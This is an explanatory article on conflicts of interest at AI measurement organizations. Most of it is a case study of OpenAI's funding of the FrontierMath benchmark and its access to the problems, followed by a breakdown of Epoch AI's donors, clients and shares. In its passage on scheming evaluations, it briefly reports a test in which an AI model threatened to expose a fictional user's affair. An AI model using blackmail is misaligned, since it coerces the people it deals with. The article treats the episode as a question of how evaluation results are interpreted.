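# Funding sources and conflicts of interest of AI measurement organizations

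## AI measurement organizations, their income and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI measurement organizations tell people outside AI companies how well AI models perform, how much computing power went into training them, and how many chips a company has and where it keeps them. Journalists quote the published figures, companies cite them in advertising, and officials use them when drafting rules. Philanthropists, governments, investors, and AI and chip companies pay for the work, so some of the money comes from funders with a stake in the results.

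### Kinds of measurement organization

A tracker keeps public data on AI models, computing power, chips or data centers. The best-known is Epoch AI, a nonprofit that began in 2022 with a dataset on the computing power behind more than a hundred machine-learning models. Epoch, as it then called itself, reported in its founding announcement that Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had already featured the work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, named policy experts, journalists and AI developers as its audience.

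Benchmark makers write fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a reasoning test that the company Scale AI wrote with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. AI developers use such benchmarks to show how a new model compares with competing models.

An evaluator is an outside organization that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims, often before the public can use the model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes measurements of what AI agents can do on a computer and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The companies being evaluated also use the results. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluations inform developers' cycle of testing, fixing and retesting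 before they decide on a release.

The ranking site Arena orders models by visitors' votes between answers from two unnamed models, and customers consult its table when they choose a model. Industry analysts sell their figures. SemiAnalysis, for example, estimates chip production and data-center construction for clients that include investors and chip companies.

Governments run their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute, which publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Ministries and other institutes use their results. Since November 2024, nine countries and the European Union have combined such efforts in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes the network's purpose as building internationally recognized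 ways to measure advanced AI.

Many organizations do several of these jobs at once. Epoch AI tracks models, writes benchmarks, scores publicly available models and sells consulting. Scale AI makes benchmarks, and CAISI's predecessor chose the company as its first outside evaluator, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. An organization like this can end up measuring its own customers.

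Evaluators disagree over whether to charge the companies they test. METR takes no money from AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally charges its clients a market rate. Epoch AI does some paid work for AI companies, though its *Funders* lists grants and donations first among its sources of income.

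| Organization | Kind | Main type of income |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tracker and benchmark maker | Donations |
| METR | Evaluator | Donations |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator | Fees from the parties it works for |
| Scale AI | Benchmark maker | Sales of data and services, including to AI developers |
| Arena | Ranking site | Investors' capital and fees from AI companies |
| SemiAnalysis | Industry analyst | Sales of research to clients |
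| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | Public budget |

### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the researchers who judge their drugs. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, set it out in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of its 2009 book on the problem. The committee defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. It drew on earlier work by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, including *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993).

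The primary interest is whatever the profession exists to serve. For a doctor, it is the patient's welfare, and for a tracker or an evaluator, it is an accurate figure for the people who rely on it. Secondary interests include money, promotion, fame and favors to friends. Most of them are legitimate within limits, since even a nonprofit has to pay its staff, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest. The committee thought it reasonable for rules to concentrate on money because money is easier to count than friendship or ambition, and therefore easier to regulate fairly, not because it is more corrupting.

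On this definition, a conflict of interest is a risk that exists whether or not it affects anyone's conduct. An evaluator that takes a company's fee has a conflict even if it reports honestly. If it alters its results for the fee, it has committed misconduct, a different offense that calls for a different procedure.

People told they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge their work, not their funding. The committee had several answers. Outsiders cannot see motives, and research involves so many small decisions that reviewing them all would be intrusive and probably inconclusive. Most people who rely on a finding cannot check it, and the few who can may finish too late to prevent the damage. Many decisions are also close, with plausible reasons on each side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust the person who made them. Even a correct finding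 can fail to persuade people when its funding is prominent.

Some rulebooks separate real conflicts of interest from apparent ones. The international guidance standard *Conflict of interest in organizations*, for example, distinguishes actual, apparent and potential conflicts. The committee argued against such a split because it implies that nothing is wrong until somebody proves that the money changed a decision. The committee's position is the better one for AI measurement, because outsiders can read a contract or a list of shareholders but cannot see how an evaluator chose its tasks.

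The committee judged a conflict's severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm would follow. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable (best measured against the recipient's whole budget), when the relationship is longer or closer, and when the professional has more freedom to use their own judgment. Harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences reach and whether anyone independent reviews the work. A small sum does not necessarily mean a conflict is minor, since even small gifts can influence people without their noticing.

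People disagree about how broadly to define a conflict of interest. Almost everyone who measures AI has opinions about it, and some went into the work because they fear the technology. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argued that convictions and training are interests but not conflicts of interest. In their view, a conflict of interest is something a person could in theory get rid of, for example by selling shares. It pushes findings in a predictable direction, and its influence can extend well beyond one individual. They cited an analysis of US drug advisory committees in which every exclusion of an expert for "intellectual" conflicts led to a decision that favored industry.

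In 2005 a Scottish judge found a tobacco company's well-paid witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts who had spent their careers on the subject. An evaluator that charges a fee could make a similar case against one funded by donations from people worried about AI. Bero and Grundy's tests support that case only in part. Under them, one researcher's worry about AI is an interest, not a conflict of interest. A single donor who pays for much of a field because of the same worry looks closer to a conflict, because an organization can refuse a grant and because the money amplifies one view across many projects.

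### Six channels

Money and loyalty can reach a measurement organization in six main ways. The examples are invented.

- Payment by the measured party, that is, by the company or state whose models, chips or conduct are under measurement. The hope of a next contract can weigh as much as the present fee, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warned that an assessor may come to lean on regular work from one AI company. Example: a firm scores a laboratory's model while bidding to write the laboratory's next test.
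- Ownership, in either direction. The measured party may own part of the measurer, or the measurer may hold shares in the measured party. Example: a chip maker buys the website that ranks its chips against a competitor's.
- In-kind support and access dependence. In-kind support is help other than cash, such as free model use or hardware. Access dependence means that an evaluator sees a company's models or documents only with the company's consent. METR has disclosed that both give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Example: an evaluator publishes a harsh report in March and learns in June that the company has no time for outside testing of its new model.
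- Donors' own holdings. A foundation may have no dealings with an AI company while its founder's fortune rises and falls with the company's value. Example: a philanthropist who owns a tenth of a laboratory pays for the tracker that estimates the laboratory's computing power.
- Personal ties and staff shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually cannot sell their shares until a set period has passed, and that assessors may later take jobs at companies they once assessed. Example: an analyst reviews the safety claims of a company in which she still holds stock.
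- National interest. A government institute answers to a state that may want its own industry to look strong or a rival's to look dangerous. Example: an institute reports that a foreign model is a year behind in the same week that its minister defends export controls on chips.

An evaluator can have conflicts through more than one channel at once. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access like that of employees. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that the two firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict. Avoiding one channel does little about the others. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described the UK institute's researchers as working away from the conflicts they would face in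 industry, which is fair for salaries and shares but does not apply to national interest.

An organization cannot easily avoid conflicts of interest by hiring people with no ties to AI companies. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole evaluation field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, added that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point in their careers.

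### How bias enters without false numbers

Funding can affect a figure without anyone falsifying it. Bero and Grundy report that money from the drug, tobacco, food and chemical industries biases research on people toward the sponsor's product, even when the methods meet high standards. They point to how researchers frame the question, how they actually carry out the study, and whether they report it in full. This evidence comes from other industries, so it shows how funding could bias AI measurement but gives little indication of how large the bias is. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* page on conflicts of interest warns that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct because the people involved may not notice it.

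Funding can influence the choice of what to measure before any measurement is made. In Bero and Grundy's example, Coca-Cola's sponsorship of public health research turned a field away from diet and toward exercise as the answer to obesity, though each study could have been sound. Similarly, an AI company could pay for a mathematics benchmark because its models are good at mathematics, and every score on it would still be correct. There is no settled standard for what to measure that would make such a choice easy to spot. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI wrote up were still asking which measures evaluators with limited money and staff should prioritize.

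AI companies largely control the timing of outside evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release in September 2026, but received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced its testing and disclosed the shortfall, but even accurate results from four days of testing can miss what a longer evaluation would have found.

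An AI company may gain from describing a test result in mild terms, while an organization that raises money on the dangers of AI may gain from describing the same result in strong terms. In July 2025 the UK institute criticized tests for "scheming", meaning covert misbehavior by AI models, and found that researchers often interpreted the results in exaggerated or unwarranted ways. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair. Most of the news coverage did not stress that the researchers had deliberately and repeatedly tried to elicit blackmail.

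Withheld results are harder to detect. In 2025, Epoch AI was unsure whether to test unreleased models because confidentiality agreements might stop it from sharing what it learned. Apollo Research starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy and relaxes it only when someone makes the case for doing so, since some findings could help people do harm. That policy is defensible, but it means readers cannot tell whether an evaluator withheld a result for safety or for a client.

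A developer with early access to a benchmark's problems can train a model on them or steer its work toward that kind of problem, so that the score rises more than the model's general ability does. Even the suspicion that a developer has done this can reduce confidence in its scores. Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's position as the only AI company with access to its FrontierMath benchmark had lowered confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models.

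### Verification bodies and outside data

A verification body is an organization appointed under an agreement to judge whether the parties comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material, but AI has no equivalent. The network of government institutes works on measurement methods and has no treaty to enforce. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the document is voluntary and concerns the companies' own safety practices.

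If several governments agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, though, a verification body would probably begin with the parties' own declarations of their chips and data centers, and it would need something to compare them with. Its inspectors could visit only the sites they knew about, and a tracker's list might include a data center that a declaration left out. Trackers also hold records from the years before any agreement, which a new body could not collect afterward. Sevilla argues for Epoch AI on the grounds that a few people close to the technology hold most of the information about AI, while everyone else gets a limited and delayed view. A new international body would start with the same limited view.

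A newspaper that prints a tracker's estimate can name the source, let readers discount it and run a correction if it proves wrong. A verification body that relies on the same estimate may be accusing a government of breaking its word, which gives that government a strong reason to attack the source. It can do so without showing that the number is wrong, by pointing to a donor with shares in a rival's AI company, or an analyst who used to work there, to suggest bias. A milder attack has already happened with far less at stake. After the UK institute criticized scheming tests, David Sacks, then Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, described the method as "effectively designed to grab headlines."

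The committee's measures of severity also imply that a grant that causes little worry when the measurement it funds appears in a newspaper chart becomes a serious conflict when that measurement supports a finding of breach, because sanctions or the collapse of the agreement could follow. Some treaty bodies already act when a conflict is only possible. UNFCCC (2010), a survey of practice across UN bodies by the UN's climate secretariat, describes the rules for experts who review hazardous chemicals under the Stockholm Convention. If a conflict of interest could arise, the convention's secretariat raises it with the expert and, where appropriate, with the government that chose the expert, and the expert may be temporarily suspended.

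How much independence a source needs also depends on how it is used. A tip can come from almost anyone if inspectors then check the site themselves, but an estimate used as evidence has to be acceptable to both the accuser and the accused. National interest makes that difficult. Epoch AI, METR, Apollo Research and SemiAnalysis are all American or British, and China does not belong to the network of government institutes. A Chinese delegation accused on the basis of these organizations' figures could object on those grounds without examining their finances.

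## FrontierMath: a benchmark OpenAI paid for and Epoch AI disclosed late

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. OpenAI paid for its development, and Epoch AI uses it to score models from OpenAI and its competitors. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI and did not explain the full arrangement until January 2025.

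The problems range from undergraduate level to research mathematics, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns the result, often a whole number. The validity of the scores depends on keeping the problems and answers secret from AI developers.

### From the first paper to the apology

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems.

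Epoch AI's paper on the benchmark, published on 7 November 2024, did not mention OpenAI. At the time, no model could solve more than about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of 25.2%. Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that this version acknowledged OpenAI in a footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see most of the solutions.

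On 18 January 2025 a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complained that mathematicians had worked on FrontierMath without knowing who was funding it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He added, "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent."

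The press took up the story within days. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) takes its title from Gary Marcus's description of OpenAI's o3 presentation. Marcus, a prominent skeptic of claims that human-level AI is near, thought OpenAI had staged the presentation to make o3 look closer to human-level AI than it was. He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Meyer asked the company a similar question and had received no answer when his article appeared.

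Besiroglu's reply needed correcting. He had reassured readers that OpenAI could not see a separate holdout set, a group of problems whose answers no AI developer has. A forum user, bruce, summarized the affair in *bruce's Shortform* and noted on 19 January that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had said this set did not exist yet. By 24 January, Besiroglu had posted a fuller apology and Epoch AI had published its clarification.

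### What the contract forbade and what it allowed

Epoch AI summarized the agreement in the clarification. Its main terms were these:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except that for a holdout set of 50 it receives only the problems.
- Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI may not give the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
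- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement.

Of these terms, the right to publish benefits the public most, because OpenAI could not suppress a poor score for its own model or a good one for a competitor's. The ban on sharing favored OpenAI, because competitors could not study the problems as it could. The ban also prevented Epoch AI from sending the problems to an outside mathematician for checking unless OpenAI agreed.

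Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement, about six weeks later. It published the paper in the meantime. OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for the delay, since disclosing that it had commissioned a very hard mathematics test would have given competitors a hint about its next model. Readers thought of FrontierMath as an independent test during those six weeks, and OpenAI then announced a record on it.

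Epoch AI said that its agreement with OpenAI allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Besiroglu said that Epoch AI had told some of them about funding from an AI laboratory, without naming it, but had not done so systematically. In his first reply, he had said that the contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. The two accounts are compatible if the secrecy covered OpenAI's identity and its particular rights but not the fact that an AI company was the sponsor. In that case, OpenAI's terms explain why the November paper did not name it, but Epoch AI alone was responsible for leaving many contributors unaware that any AI company was involved.

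Epoch AI did not say whether it could also have told the public that an unnamed AI company was paying for the benchmark. If the November paper had included this, readers would have known to ask who the company was and what it could see.

### What the contributors objected to

Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath told her they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. According to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), she added that most were unsure they would have taken part had they known. Six is a small share of the more than 60 contributors, and Hong reported their views secondhand, but Epoch AI conceded that many contributors had been unaware of the details.

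The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. According to the LessWrong post, most believed the work would stay private and only Epoch AI would use it. Some people will work for a nonprofit, or accept lower pay from one, but would refuse the same job for an AI company. Others worry about the dangers of AI and would help measure its progress but not speed it up. These contributors lost the chance to make that choice, whether or not OpenAI ever misused the problems.

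Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Critics replied that Epoch AI should get the promise in writing, and one contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. The promise also didn't cover using the problems to choose between experimental versions of a model. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, suggested that OpenAI might use the problems to check a process reward model, a second model that grades the individual steps of the first one's reasoning.

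Nat McAleese of OpenAI also denied this broader use, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. His statement covers more than the verbal agreement did, but both depend on OpenAI's word.

The fear that FrontierMath would speed up OpenAI's research seems weaker than the fear that OpenAI's access would spoil the test. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* conceded that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians and built a similar set without much delay. A few hundred problems add little to what a large company can buy, but they make up the whole benchmark, so even slight tuning to them could distort a score.

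Epoch AI apologized for the poor communication. It promised to give all contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose benchmark sponsorship and data access agreements publicly, without being asked. It also said it was contacting existing contributors individually.

### Whether OpenAI's access raised its scores

The 25.2% score that made FrontierMath famous came from OpenAI's own test of o3, in which Epoch AI took no part. OpenAI held the solutions to the problems it used. Glazer thought the score was genuine and said that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But OpenAI used the score in its marketing, so it stood to gain from a high number. Its better reason to be honest was that Epoch AI would be free to test the model once it was public.

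Glazer also said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test on the holdout set. In posts collected in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*, he wrote that Epoch AI would pick the holdout problems at random from a larger batch of new ones, produced in the same way as the rest, and test o3 on them before OpenAI had seen them. "This will be airtight," he wrote. As of March 2025, no holdout result seemed to be public.

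Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that customers could use, and on 18 April 2025 it reported a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, pointed out that both the model and the set of problems had changed since December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power per question or used a more powerful scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it run code and make several attempts. OpenAI may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

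Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had already said during the December livestream that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings," meaning that it used a great deal of computing power while answering. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later found. The score above 25% therefore came from a version of o3 that the public never received.

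The drop from 25% to 10% does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. If it had, the public model would probably have reproduced some of the answers too, and OpenAI still had the solutions to most of the problems in the April test. The drop does not rule out training either, because Epoch AI changed several things at once. Isolating the effect of access would require testing the same model under the same conditions on problems whose solutions OpenAI can see and on problems whose solutions it can't.

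Epoch AI published such a comparison in early 2026, after OpenAI gave it pre-release access to GPT-5.4 Pro for testing. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* broke the scores down by whether OpenAI could see the problems. Tiers 1–3 are the original set, and Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems. The counts leave out the few problems Epoch AI has made public.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
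|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problems OpenAI can see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI can see | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where it does not | 42% | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3 the model did better on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, as one would expect if access helped, but in Tier 4 it did much better on problems OpenAI had no access to. Epoch AI reported that neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could account for both.

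The Tiers 1–3 result is weak evidence in either direction, because OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 of those problems. With so few, a gap smaller than roughly 15 percentage points would not be statistically significant by the usual test. An advantage of 5 or even 10 points could therefore go undetected, though the best models from different companies often differ by less than 10 points. OpenAI can also read all 290 problem statements and could in principle have worked out the missing answers, so the comparison measures the benefit of having the solutions, not the benefit of having seen the problems.

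Tier 4 is the cleaner test because Epoch AI withholds 20 of its problems from OpenAI, along with their solutions. The model solved about 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI can see and 11 of the 20 withheld ones, but these numbers are small and the withheld problems may be easier. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that it had solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and that OpenAI could not see five of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had no special access, came within one problem of GPT-5 Pro's score on a single run.

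Holdout sets also have a practical weakness, because testing a model through its developer's own service requires Epoch AI to send the developer the problem text. Epoch AI ran the Chinese company DeepSeek's model on another firm's servers for data security. But when it ran GPT-5 Pro in OpenAI's web app, it sent OpenAI even the withheld Tier 4 problems, though not their solutions.

The published comparisons give no good evidence that access raised OpenAI's scores, and they make a very large effect unlikely for the two models tested. They do not cover the version of o3 that scored 25.2%.

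### The harder problems and the 2026 audit

OpenAI also commissioned the harder Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI announced this in the January 2025 clarification, where it also said that a client normally owns commissioned work. Its later posts on Tier 4 describe what OpenAI can see but don't discuss ownership. The access terms improved with Tier 4. OpenAI received every problem and about four-fifths of the solutions for Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI kept 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems entirely to itself.

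Errors in FrontierMath's problems, which Epoch AI announced in 2026, were a larger defect than the benchmark's funding. On 11 May, Epoch AI reported that a review done partly with AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that most of the flags were probably valid and that people would check them. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

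OpenAI was also a client for this work. Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects for the company but doesn't give an amount. This is a conflict of interest, because a company that pays to correct a test of its own models may care more about the errors that cost those models points. The way the errors were found could unintentionally produce a similar bias. When the AI used in a review disagrees with an official answer, the reviewers recheck that answer, so they tend to find the errors on which that AI was right. Human checking reduces this risk but does not remove it, because people check the flagged problems more closely than the rest.

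In January 2026, Epoch AI made a smaller correction, to two Tier 4 problems. One had a fault in its grading program, and when Epoch AI regraded the old answers, the only models that gained were five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other had a fault in its wording. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Both corrections therefore helped only OpenAI. They were probably fair, since OpenAI's models were among the strongest on the tier then, and Epoch AI published enough detail for anyone to see which models gained.

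The June correction did not obviously favor OpenAI. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reported that scores rose across the board and that the ranking of the models hardly changed. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, ranked first on the corrected Tier 4 at about 88%.

OpenAI took the lead in September, when it announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had reached 98% on Tier 4. Vellum, a software vendor, reproduced the more exact figures from OpenAI's table, which were 97.6% for Astra and 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The corrected tier has 41 private problems, so these scores correspond to 40 problems solved by Astra and 36 by each Claude model.

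Special access can explain very little of Astra's score. If Epoch AI withheld the same problems as before, apart from the seven it removed, OpenAI could have seen at least 13 of the 41 only through testing. Astra missed just one problem, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. Its lead over Anthropic is only four problems, so access could still have affected that.

The errors also make the funding dispute seem less important. For a year and a half, people argued over whether OpenAI's access had added some points to its scores, while errors in the benchmark caused correct answers to be marked wrong for every company. Digital Applied estimated that the correction raised Claude Fable 5's score by about ten points. The secrecy that protects a benchmark from AI developers also keeps out mathematicians who might have found its mistakes earlier, and OpenAI's veto over sharing the problems made outside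 review harder.

Epoch AI has since built a benchmark of unsolved research problems, so there are no answers to leak. A program called a verifier checks whether a proposed solution works. On its *FrontierMath* page for these open problems, Epoch AI offers the verifiers for a fee and commits to uniform, non-exclusive access. OpenAI paid for work on the verifier in 2026, but under that commitment it cannot buy the kind of advantage over competitors that it had with the original problems.

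### Whether Epoch AI kept its promises

Epoch AI has largely kept its commitments on public disclosure. It states OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's results pages, including *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. When it reported results for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, it gave the number of problems OpenAI could see. It has also applied this policy to other companies. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and a gift of computing credits, said it had signed no confidentiality agreement, and published a Tier 4 score of 2%.

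Epoch AI lists its projects for OpenAI without saying how much OpenAI paid, and says that it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. One outside estimate from January 2025, based on job advertisements and the fee per problem, put the cost of FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch AI never promised to publish amounts, but without them readers cannot work out how much of its income came from OpenAI, which matters for judging the conflict of interest. The payment for the audit is also easy to miss. It appears in the list of clients, but the main text of the pages that present the corrected problems mentions only OpenAI's funding of the benchmark's development.

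The promise to contributors is much harder for outsiders to check, because only the mathematicians can confirm what they are told before they agree to take part. Several dozen of them were due to meet at a two-day symposium in 2025 to finish the Tier 4 problems. OpenAI's role was public by then, so contributors were far less likely to be caught unawares, but Epoch AI still may not have explained the terms to each of them.

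## Epoch AI's accounts: one main donor, AI company clients and AI shares

Epoch AI publishes the names of its main donors and clients. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the donations whose amounts Epoch AI discloses. Epoch AI's clients include four companies whose AI models it scores, and it does not disclose what any of them paid. It also invests some of its own money in AI and chip companies.

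### Donations

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors, mainly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On 1 November 2026, Epoch AI's funding page listed nine grants from Coefficient Giving, the earliest from June 2022.

| Donor | Listed donations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
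| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | 100% |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so about $1.2 million of the total traces back to him. Coefficient Giving's largest grant, $22.7 million, came in October 2026. Without that month's donations, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 93%.

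The total leaves out gifts under $70,000, a grant from Schmidt Sciences whose amount Epoch AI does not state, and all payments from clients. The 96% is therefore Coefficient Giving's share of listed donations, and its share of Epoch AI's whole income must be lower.

### Clients

Epoch AI's list of paid work includes AI companies, investors and governments. These are the main ones:

| Client | Work |
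|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024/25); a data audit and a verifier for FrontierMath's open problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); a test of its "AI co-mathematician" (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Bridgewater Associates | Consultations (2025/26) |
| Sequoia Capital | Research on trends in reinforcement learning (2025) |
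| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024/25) |

Epoch AI's other figures allow a rough estimate of what clients pay in total. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) said it raised $10.3 million from "donors and collaborators" that year, 40% more than in 2024. That implies about $7.4 million in 2024, but the listed donations for that year total only $4.2 million. The other $3.1 million or so, about two-fifths of the year's money, must have come from clients and unlisted gifts. The same subtraction for 2025 leaves only about $0.3 million, which seems low for a year with 13 commissioned projects, so Epoch AI may have counted some grants in a different year from the one on its list. Over both years, it raised about $3.5 million more than the listed donations, a fifth of the money raised.

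The distinction between donors and clients is also unclear. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* page now lists Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, as a donor, but an older version listed it under "collaborations", next to OpenAI. Sentinel Bio paid for an analysis of biological AI models, which included a private report.

Google DeepMind funded research that was broader than a single benchmark. It commissioned *AI in 2030*, a report in which Epoch AI concluded that the likely obstacles to further growth in computing power, electricity and data could probably be overcome. That conclusion suits Google DeepMind, whose owner is spending heavily on data centers. Google DeepMind also commissioned a paper on how to put scores from different benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI then used the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks Google's models against those of other developers.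 Epoch AI launched the index independently, and the funding alone is no evidence that the method favors Google. But a government that disliked its country's ranking could truthfully say that a company with models in the index had paid for the research behind it.

Some of Epoch AI's work for clients stays private. *Work with our experts* offers customers answers within 24 hours, market forecasts and monitoring of data centers, including sites not yet in the public database. Investors can therefore learn things before the public does. In 2025, Epoch AI's director, Sevilla, described a compromise in which it wrote private reports for Sentinel Bio and ARIA, a British research funding agency, but released the underlying data to everyone. The data-center monitoring offer includes no commitment to release the data.

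### Rules for accepting work

Epoch AI asks itself six questions before it accepts a client:

- Will the client make important decisions about AI?
- Will the project improve Epoch AI's understanding of AI?
- Will Epoch AI be able to publish the work?
- Will Epoch AI have full editorial independence over whatever it can publish?
- Can Epoch AI learn from the client?
- Is the price at least what an industry consultant would charge?

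The question about editorial independence is an improvement. Sevilla's June 2025 list, published five months after the FrontierMath dispute, did not include it. But the question does not cover private reports or specify who decides what is publishable. Epoch AI does not publish some of its work, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects.

None of the six questions is about whether Epoch AI also measures the client's work. The first question favors such clients, because the companies that build the leading models make many of the most important decisions about AI. Epoch AI says it prefers decision-makers, "especially in government", and learns from their feedback which problems matter most. It also says that profits from clients mainly subsidize its public research. That is a good use of the money, but losing a large client would therefore hurt the public research too.

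### AI and chip shares

Epoch AI puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, within what it calls a diversified portfolio. It says it does so because gains would increase its capacity "in scenarios when our work matters most". If AI advances quickly, both the value of the shares and the demand for good data on AI will grow. The shares may fall if AI stalls, but there will then be less to track.

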